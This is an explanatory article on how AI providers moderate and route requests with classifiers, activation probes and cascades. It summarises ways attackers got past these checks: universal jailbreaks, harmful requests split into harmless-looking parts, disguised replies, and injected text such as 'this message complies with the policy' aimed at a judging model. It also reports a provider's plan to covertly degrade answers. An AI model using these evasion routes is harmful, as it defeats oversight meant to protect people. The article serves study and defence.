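# Classifier-based content moderation and request routing in deployed AI systems

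## What moderation classifiers and request routers do

Classifier-based content moderation uses automated systems to judge the requests people send to an AI model and the model's answers. A moderation classifier scores how likely a piece of content is to fall under a category of harm, such as threats of violence or malicious software development. The company that runs the model defines those categories and decides how to respond to a high score. It may block the request, hold it for review or send it to a different model. A request router is the software that chooses which model answers a request.

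The classifiers are often language models themselves, smaller than the one they monitor. Anthropic uses versions of its own model, Claude, that staff have instructed or specially trained to detect particular types of violation, and several can run on one conversation at once, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs comparable systems. Both companies have published the most detail about the systems that cover biology and computer security, the two fields where they fear the worst misuse.

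### The path of one request

A person who asks a model to find the security flaw in some code may maintain that code and want to repair it, or may want to break into a stranger's server that runs it. The request would be worded the same way in both cases. Security specialists call such a request dual-use, meaning that it can serve beneficial or harmful ends.

Software can check this request at four points, the first of which is the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, its most capable general-release line. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and the model's stored memory of the user. They therefore check the pasted code as well as the question about it, and content the user never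 typed can trigger a block.

Some classifiers examine the model's internal states. A language model computes its answer through a long series of numerical values called activations, and some patterns in them tend to appear when the model is about to produce a harmful answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for these patterns. OpenAI added such classifiers to two of its models in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When the pattern looks suspicious, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and then either ends the answer or lets it continue. SC Media, a security news outlet, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 has a similar two-stage design, in which a probe screens the activations and a second classifier makes the final decision.

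The third point is the reply itself. OpenAI checks all conversations with the GPT-5.6 models using a cascade, in which a fast classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower model. The classifier determines only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The code request would almost certainly count as cybersecurity, so the safety reasoner would determine whether to block the response. Because these checks run while the model writes, a block can arrive partway through an answer. Developers should then discard the partial answer, according to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for people who build on Claude.

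The last check comes after the model has answered, sometimes long after. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human one. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for conduct that appears to break the rules only in aggregate. For example, a single request to find a flaw would be weak evidence of misuse, but the evidence would be much stronger if a user made four hundred such requests in a weekend, each about a different company's code.

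### Refusal, block and switch

Users tend to describe all of this as "the AI refused". Three different events hide under that phrase.

In a model refusal, the main model declines the request, as its developers trained it to do. It writes the refusal like any other answer, so it can give reasons or help with part of the task. In a classifier block, a separate system intervenes, possibly before the main model has written anything. If the block comes before any output, Claude's API returns a successful response with no content, a stop reason of "refusal", and usually a category such as "cyber".

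Model refusals and classifier blocks are confused partly because they share a label. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain to developers that the two are distinct although both appear as "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier fired. The category can be empty, though, and then developers don't have that information. Even security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted may encounter both refusals and blocks, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

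A model that declines a request may change course when the person explains that the code is theirs, but that explanation affects a classifier's decision only as much as the classifier's training allows. Resending the request does not help either. Bricken and colleagues point out that the blocked content is still in the conversation history, so it triggers the same block.

In the third event, a router passes the request to another model. Anthropic calls this "fallback" when a less capable model takes over a blocked request. On the API, only a classifier's decision triggers fallback, so the request doesn't switch models if the main model itself refuses. The Claude apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

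Providers choose whether to be this open. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to subtly lower the quality of answers, without a visible block, for prompts that seemed aimed at building rival language models. Users would not have been able to tell a degraded answer from an ordinary poor one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's help pages now list a narrow set of tasks in that field among those that visibly switch models.

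### Routing by difficulty and routing by risk

A router can also serve to save time and money, with no connection to preventing harm. It estimates how much work a request needs and chooses a model accordingly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a set of models, some quick and cheap, others slower models that reason for longer. With such a set, a router can send a request for a packing list to a quick model and a hard proof to a slow one.

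Risk-based routing chooses a model by estimating what could go wrong with a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this kind of routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 because it was less capable in cybersecurity.

A router may also send a risky conversation to the model expected to handle it best, rather than to a weaker one. ChatGPT's router at first sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). By October 2025, OpenAI was sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give users a helpful reply sooner.

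Routing by difficulty and routing by risk can conflict. A subtle security flaw is hard to find, so a router based on difficulty would send the pasted code to the strongest model available, while one based on risk might send it to a different model.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier's score is often a number between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score is above a set threshold. If a provider sets the threshold for cyber misuse at 0.7, a request that scores 0.64 goes through and one that scores 0.71 does not, even though the scores differ by only 0.07.

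Some of those decisions will be wrong. The table sorts 100 requests by what they really were and what the classifier did with them. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The 9 harmless requests that the classifier flagged are false positives. The 2 harmful ones that it let through are false negatives. Three ratios follow:

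- **Recall** is the share of harmful content that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged content that really is harmful: 8 of 17, or about 47 percent.
- **The base rate** is the share of all traffic that is harmful before any filtering: 10 of 100, or 10 percent.

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces the number of harmless requests it flags but increases the number of harmful ones it misses. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier might flag 6 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones, for a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 60 percent. With a much lower threshold, it might flag all 10 harmful requests along with 30 harmless ones, so three quarters of the flagged requests would be harmless. Real traffic usually contains a far smaller share of harmful requests than this example, which lowers precision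 further.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Recall alone gives little indication of how a classifier affects users, because a classifier that flagged every request would have a recall of 100 percent. OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8 percent in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity for the full GPT-5.6 monitoring system, on test cases it made deliberately hard. It does not report precision alongside these figures.

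### Why add a classifier to a model that already declines

Claude and GPT models learn in training to refuse dangerous requests. The most practical reason to add a separate classifier is that developers can train one quickly. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards with prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government had lifted the controls.

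The reported technique was close to the request about the pasted code, so the fix also affected people who send such requests innocently. The new classifier flagged harmless work more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also found that several less capable models, both its own and other companies', could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Providers can loosen a classifier in the same way. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Anthropic did not describe any change to Fable 5 itself in either case.

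The separation also lets a provider offer the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is available to the public and has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which vetted people and organisations can get.

Retraining a classifier takes less computing power than retraining the model it guards, because the classifier is much smaller. But running it can take a lot, because it has to check all the traffic. Anthropic put the load at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is a good reason to screen traffic with a classifier that needs little computing power before using one that needs more.

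The last reason to use a separate classifier is that it gives a second chance to catch an error. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10 of every 100 harmful requests and the classifier misses 20 of every 100. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 in 100 requests get past both, but if the classifier misses every request that the model wrongly answers, all 10 get through. OpenAI therefore trains its models to handle biology requests safely in a separate process from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

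One of OpenAI's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the extra layer can matter. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on many tasks. OpenAI tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0 percent of the time, and after further fixes it did not succeed at all.

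That result covers one known attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing on the same system, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts, which a real attacker could not. But a real attacker could still keep searching for a wording that makes both layers fail at once, and the optimistic figure of 2 in 100 rests on the assumption that nobody does.

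### What reaches the classifier

For now, someone who pastes in source code and asks for its vulnerabilities will probably get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to generate exploits, scan compiled programs or carry out penetration tests (trial attacks on a system) may fall back to an older model. Fable 5.1 also lets users search source code for flaws at every access level, though its safety margin still catches some harmless work. OpenAI permits human-led searches and restricts large automated ones to customers in its trusted access programme.

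These rules depend on features that software can observe: whether a request involves source code or a compiled program, whether it involves finding a flaw or exploiting it, and whether it is one person's question or part of an automated run. These features partly stand in for context that the software cannot observe. Anthropic writes that this context separates legitimate from harmful cases of the riskier security tasks: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Having the source code is some evidence of authorization, since a company has its own source code and an intruder often has only the compiled program. It is no evidence when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code.

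A classifier receives only some of the facts that decide whether a request is harmful, and a better threshold cannot make up for the ones it lacks. It receives the question, the code, whatever else the model has read, and perhaps the activations and the draft reply. Anthropic is also beginning to factor in signals about how far it can trust an account. None of these inputs include the owner's permission or what the person does with the answer afterwards. The harm also may not lie in any one request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across several sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole.

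## How a provider's written policy becomes a classifier

A moderation classifier starts as a written policy. Staff describe the content they want to detect and divide it into categories, then need software to apply those descriptions to millions of messages. They can train a classifier on examples labeled by people, or on examples that a language model generates from a written list of rules. They can also give the policy's text to a reasoning model each time it judges a message, which requires no training for that particular policy. The choice affects how fast a provider can change a rule and how much each judgment costs.

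### Policy categories

OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that developers use to screen text and images, has 13 fixed categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the service, defines each one in a sentence or two. Several are subtypes of others. For instance, "harassment/threatening" is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. Abuse counts as hate only if it is based on race, religion or another trait on OpenAI's list, so abuse aimed at chess players, which is OpenAI's example, counts as harassment instead.

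A classifier's taxonomy, or set of categories, also limits what it can report. The phrase "how to shoplift" belongs in OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing illicit acts. Microsoft's Foundry platform, where companies run AI models, sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Shoplifting fits none of the four, so a filter that applied those categories perfectly would still let the phrase through.

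Microsoft divides each category into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. Its written definitions count a slur quoted in a research paper or dictionary as low-severity hate, so a customer who blocks everything rated "low" or higher would also block these quotations.

### One sentence under two policies

Many doctors would agree with the sentence "Jehovah's Witnesses are wrong to refuse blood transfusions for their children," and many Witnesses would find it offensive. Whether it is hateful content depends on whose definition a moderator applies.

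Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, the hate category covers content that would "discriminate, criticize, insult, denounce, or dehumanize" people on the basis of an identity such as religion. The sentence names a religious group and criticises it for something its members do because of their religion, so on a literal reading of the policy it counts as hate.

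OpenAI's hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on religion and other traits. On a literal reading, the sentence is not hate, because it disapproves of a decision without expressing or encouraging hatred of the people who make it. It is also hard to call harassment, so OpenAI's classifier should leave it unflagged.

Most of the difference comes from the word "criticize". Under Microsoft's definitions, the sentence would probably be low-severity hate, which includes "judgmental, or opinionated views". The customer's settings would then determine whether the system blocks it.

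A defender of the AWS wording could reply that the sentence criticises a medical decision, not an identity, and so falls outside the definition. Two careful human reviewers might well disagree about this. A policy writer could settle it by adding a rule that allows criticism of a religious practice but forbids claims that believers are inferior.

These labels come from reading the published definitions by hand. The companies' classifiers may label the sentence differently, because a classifier trained on examples does not take the definition as input.

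### Training on labelled examples

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) outlines a repeating cycle for training the Moderation API classifier. OpenAI collects real messages and removes identifying details. Experts label the messages, and OpenAI trains the classifier on the labels. It then uses active learning, which selects the new messages whose labels would improve the classifier most, often those for which its predictions are least certain. Experts label these too, and OpenAI generates some artificial examples to fill gaps before training again.

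The policy shapes the labels, but the classifier receives only the labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the rest. If most of the training sentences about religious minorities are abusive, for example, it may infer the wrong rule, treat any negative sentence about such a group as hate, and flag the sentence about transfusions.

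OpenAI has had to correct for such biases. It took sentence templates that tended to produce hateful predictions, such as "[blank] is selfish", and filled the blank with real demographic groups to make hateful examples and with objects such as "black blanket" to make safe ones. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

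Changing a rule is slow under this method. To add the rule about religious practices, the team would have to find every affected example in its training data, relabel them, collect more if there were too few, and retrain. Customers may also have to reset thresholds they tuned to the current scores, since OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

The provider does most of the work before the classifier goes live, by labelling examples and training the model. After that, each judgment is fast and takes little compute. The method therefore suits harms that are common and well understood, where the provider has plenty of examples and expects its rules to stay the same.

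### Generating examples from a constitution

For some harms there are few real examples to label. Hardly anyone sends a chatbot a competent plan for making a nerve agent, for example, but a provider wants its classifier to recognise the first one that arrives.

A team can write a list of what is allowed and what is forbidden in a given field. Anthropic, which uses this approach for its Constitutional Classifiers, calls the list a constitution. A language model then writes many prompts and replies to match each entry. Each example takes its label from the entry that produced it, so nobody has to label the examples one by one. The team can also ask the model for translations, paraphrases and versions disguised to get past a filter. The team then trains a classifier on these examples, tests it on harmless material, and revises the list if the classifier flags too much.

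A constitution's entries on allowed content matter as much as its entries on forbidden content. Suppose a constitution forbids claims that followers of a religion are inferior and contains nothing else on the subject. The generated examples of hate would all be about religion, and the classifier could learn to flag the topic itself. If the constitution also had an entry allowing criticism of religious practices, the model would write thousands of harmless sentences about fasting, dress, divorce and transfusions. The classifier could then learn to distinguish criticism of a practice from contempt for the people who follow it.

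To change a rule, the team edits the list, generates new examples for the affected entries and retrains the classifier. This takes computing time but avoids a new round of large-scale labelling. Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules in August 2026 also required retraining.

Microsoft sells a service that combines human and generated examples. A customer writes a definition of up to 1,000 characters and supplies at least 50 examples of the content to detect, with harmless examples optional. A language model adds more examples, and the service trains a new classifier on the full set, which can take several hours. The service handles only English text and allows three categories per user. For urgent incidents, Microsoft has a quicker version that compares new text or images with samples of the offending material, using a search for similar meaning and a lightweight classifier.

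A model that applies a policy entry incorrectly when generating examples may mislabel every example for that entry, whereas human labellers make scattered mistakes. Generated examples may also be tidier than what people type. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse to write the harmful examples, so the team may need a version without that training. For these reasons, a provider still needs some real, human-labelled content for testing, even if it used none for training.

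### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a policy and a piece of content and classify the content under that policy. The models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and their weights are open, so anyone can download and run them. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can read those steps to see how the model arrived at a label.

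OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that reviews flagged GPT-5.6 conversations. The company trained the tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This method also uses human judgments, but it uses them to teach the model the general skill of applying a policy.

A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes the policy as a prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating explicitly which rules take precedence when they conflict. The models can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but in early testing 400 to 600 tokens worked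 best. A developer can include several policies at once, with a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

Drafting mistakes then affect the labels directly. The guide's sample spam policy has severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and an instruction to lower the severity by one when a case is unclear. An unclear case at level 2, such as an unsolicited advertisement for an online course, would drop to level 1, which doesn't exist in the policy. Level 0 is acceptable and level 2 is spam, so the policy doesn't specify which label the model should give the advertisement.

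To change a rule, the developer edits the policy's text. They could add the sentence about religious practices, run the new policy on some test cases and start using it the same afternoon. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it launches models, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns what the real risks are. An organisation can also share a written policy with another as a document. OpenAI published a set of rules for protecting teenagers this way in March 2026, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

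That flexibility requires more computation for every judgment. A service that checks a million messages a day against a 500-token policy has to process 500 million tokens of policy daily, in addition to the messages and the reasoning, though software can reuse some of the work of reading the same text. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16 percent of total compute in some of its launches, but did not give an average.

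To reduce computation, OpenAI screens content with small classifiers first. In some cases it also runs the reasoning model in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if the model detects something unsafe. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step as the system produces them.

The method is most attractive when a threat is new, when a policy has many fine distinctions, or when the developer has too few examples to train a classifier. For example, a small games forum that wants to remove posts about cheating probably has a page of rules but no labelled data.

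### How well the reasoning models apply a policy

OpenAI's main test asked each model to judge a text under several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results as "multi-policy accuracy", the share of texts that a model labeled correctly under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
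| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safeguard training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safeguard training) | 32.1% |

A model can score 46.3 percent and still answer most individual questions correctly. For example, if a model were right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right on only about 47 percent of texts. OpenAI did not report how many policies each text involved, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3 percent score.

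The bigger safeguard model scores 3.1 points above GPT-5, a much larger general model, and the smaller one scores 0.4 points above it. OpenAI gives no margin of error for this test, and a gap of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The improvement over the two gpt-oss models at the bottom of the table, which OpenAI started from, is more convincing. They are the same size as their safeguard versions and lack only the extra training, which raised accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller.

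The test also used OpenAI's own policies and labels, so the models OpenAI had trained to match its experts may have had an advantage over GPT-5 that they would lose under another company's rules.

The safeguard models outscored GPT-5 on one of two public datasets and trailed it on the other. OpenAI reported F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, both safeguard models scored 82.9 percent and GPT-5 scored 79.8. On ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to an open-source chatbot, GPT-5 scored 81.0 percent, the larger safeguard model 79.3 and the smaller 79.9.

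Those scores partly measure how well the policy fits the dataset. For ToxicChat, which was already labelled, OpenAI wrote a short policy adapted from its internal ones. A model that applied this policy perfectly would still lose points wherever the labellers had followed a different rule. Similarly, the sentence about transfusions would count as an error if someone tested OpenAI's definition against labels based on Amazon's.

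OpenAI acknowledges that the older method, training a classifier on labelled examples, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when there are tens of thousands of good examples. It suggests that developers consider this method for more complex risks. The user guide puts the requirement at only "thousands of examples" and describes the trained classifier as likely to do better. OpenAI published no figures for this comparison, the one developers most need when choosing between the methods.

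These models can invent material in their written reasoning, including rules that are not in the policy. A plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy correctly, so a reviewer has to compare the explanation with the policy itself.

The models can also follow instructions in the content they are meant to judge. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which is supposed to take priority, and the content in the user message. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8 percent of the time and the smaller one 51.2 percent, and both did worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI ran that test on ordinary chat, so the rates may differ for classification. Still, spammers who suspect that a language model will read their message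 have a reason to add "this message complies with the policy".

### The tools on offer

Most developers adopt a moderation tool built by someone else. The large cloud companies sell filters with ready-made categories and some room for customisation. Google's Model Armor also scans for personal data and malicious links, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Microsoft builds its Foundry guardrails on the classifiers of its Azure AI Content Safety service. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails let customers block exact words and add forbidden topics, such as illegal investment advice in a bank's assistant, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

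Meta's Llama Guard 4 is an open-weight classifier. NVIDIA, which hosts a copy, says the model uses the categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, plus one for the abuse of tools that run code. Developers can also write their own categories into Llama Guard's prompt, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, although OpenAI's user guide groups Llama Guard with models that have fixed definitions of "unsafe", including Google's ShieldGemma.

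| Tool | Categories | Input | Adjustable threshold | Custom policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 13, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Text; images for 6 categories | Yes: a score from 0 to 1 for each category | No |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard (open weights) | Whatever the developer defines | Text | No numerical score; the policy can define severity levels | Yes, as written text |
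| Google Cloud Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material; also prompt attacks, personal data and malicious links | Text, documents, images | Three confidence levels for most categories | Topic rules; the customer's own patterns for sensitive data |
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; also prompt attacks and copied material, among others | Text, images | Three severity levels | Yes, from a definition and examples |
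| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Text, images | Three strengths, or off | Forbidden topics and word lists |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 (open weights) | MLCommons categories, plus code interpreter abuse | Text, images | Returns labels, not graded levels | Yes, in the prompt |

If a developer sends OpenAI's service an image without text, it returns a score of 0 for the seven categories that don't support images, including hate. This looks the same as a clean result, but it means the service did not check the image for those categories. Detecting images of child sexual abuse requires separate tools on some platforms. OpenAI offers approved organisations a dedicated classifier for these images. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, customers may not use Azure AI Content Safety to detect them.

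The threshold settings are even easier to misread. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "high" is the strictest setting in Bedrock Guardrails and blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful. In Google's Model Armor, "high" flags only near-certain violations, so a developer who copied the setting from Bedrock would get the most lenient filtering instead of the strictest. Microsoft's "high" also flags the least, catching only the most severe content, but Microsoft describes it as "most restrictive" in its documentation.

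Another difference is that Microsoft's levels measure the severity of the content, while Amazon's and Google's measure the classifier's confidence. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate. A classifier could be almost certain that this is an insult and still correctly rate its severity as low.

Several of these products are older than their names suggest, and others will soon be shut down. In June 2026, OpenAI still described the Moderation API's "latest" model as the version from September 2024. That version is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Google's Perspective API, which researchers and publishers have long used to score comments for toxicity, will close after December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs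 Perspective, cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migrating. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator, the predecessor of Azure AI Content Safety, on March 15, 2027.

When a provider retires a classifier, developers who tuned thresholds to its scores can't reuse them with a replacement that has different definitions, so they have to test their own content again and set new thresholds. Developers who run a downloaded model such as Llama Guard 4 can keep the same version indefinitely, but they pay for the hardware and have to find out for themselves when it misses new kinds of abuse.

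## What the classifier reads: prompts, replies and internal activations

A classifier may read the user's prompt, the model's reply, the reply together with the conversation that led to it, or the model's internal activations. The choice affects which harms the classifier can detect, how early it can intervene and how much computing power it uses.

### Prompts and replies on their own

A classifier that reads only the prompt can block a request before the model starts to reply, but it has no information about the reply itself. Someone who pastes in code and asks for its vulnerabilities might receive a list of lines to repair, a working exploit or a refusal, and the classifier would give the same score in all three cases.

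A classifier that reads only the reply checks the text that could cause harm, so it can flag an exploit even when the prompt looked innocent, and a refusal gives it little to flag. It has to run while the model is writing, because the user may have read most of the reply before it is complete. It also doesn't see the prompt, so it can't tell whether "Yes, but double the second ingredient" is advice about pancakes or about explosives.

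Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier that scored replies as they streamed to the user. The output classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier could block attempts to get around it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a constitution.

The pair of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic also challenged outsiders to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

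In further testing, two kinds of attack got past both classifiers, as Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). One kind split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts scattered through the prompt. The other got the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that the reply made no sense without the prompt. Neither classifier read both the prompt and the reply, so neither could connect them.

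Disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two such attacks. Someone following the model's instructions in a laboratory would therefore run into many mistakes. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that a more careful attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

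### The exchange classifier

Anthropic addressed this problem by giving a single classifier both sides of the conversation. This exchange classifier first reads the prompt and can block it straight away. As the model writes, the classifier scores the reply in small batches of tokens, using the whole conversation up to that point. The system stores the results of processing earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text with each batch.

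Classifying the prompt and reply together required no new training method. Anthropic found that its ordinary input classifiers also worked well on full exchanges, so it used one. This took about 50 percent more compute than the separate classifiers, because a larger model, adapted from Claude Haiku 3.5, now had to check the replies instead of a small one.

To compare the designs, Anthropic asked testers to find universal jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Any attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

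Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older, separate classifiers and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but the difference could be due to chance. At the first rate, testers would find an average of about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer roughly one time in five. The systems also guarded different models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

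The time it took to find attacks is further evidence for the new design. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

Exchange classifiers read text, while an activation probe reads the main model's activations. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of thousands of these values. A linear probe multiplies each value by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

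$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The total, $z_t$, is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 that the content is harmful, a logit of 2 to about 0.88, and a logit of −4 to about 0.02. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model, because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

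A single token can produce a stray high score, as "toxin" might in a crossword clue. To prevent such false alarms, the researchers averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That one token alone would give a probability above 0.99, but the average logit is about −3.4, which gives a probability of only 0.03. Consistently raised logits still produce a high probability after averaging. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the probability would be 0.88.

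In deployment, the system uses a slightly different average. It mixes each new score into a running average, so older tokens have less and less influence, and it only has to store one number instead of the last 16 scores.

Training the probe raises another problem because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same question about how vaccines work and only one turns to making a pathogen more dangerous, the shared opening appears once under a harmful label and once under a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 0.5, even though it is harmless.

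The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$, where $\bar{z}_t$ is the token's smoothed logit. A token with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a smoothed logit of −4. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the conversation becomes harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a system where one flag is enough to end the reply.

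Probes use very little computing power because the main model has already calculated the activations. In the paper's example, based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as many as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its words. Recorded attacks can't show whether this is true, because the attackers had no chance to adapt them to the probe.

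Activations have some practical disadvantages too. Because their patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Only the organisation running a model can read its activations, so developers using the model through an API can't add their own probes. A probe also produces a number with no explanation, so a reviewer who wants to know why it flagged something has to read the text.

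### What a cascade costs

The low cost of a probe makes it a natural first stage in a cascade. The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$C = c_1 + f \cdot c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage.

Anthropic's first cascade screened traffic with a model about a third the size of the larger classifier and escalated about 10 percent of exchanges to that classifier. If the larger classifier uses 100 units of computing power per exchange, the cascade would use an average of 33 + 0.10 × 100, or 43 units. Screening accounts for 33 of those units, so escalating even fewer exchanges would save little.

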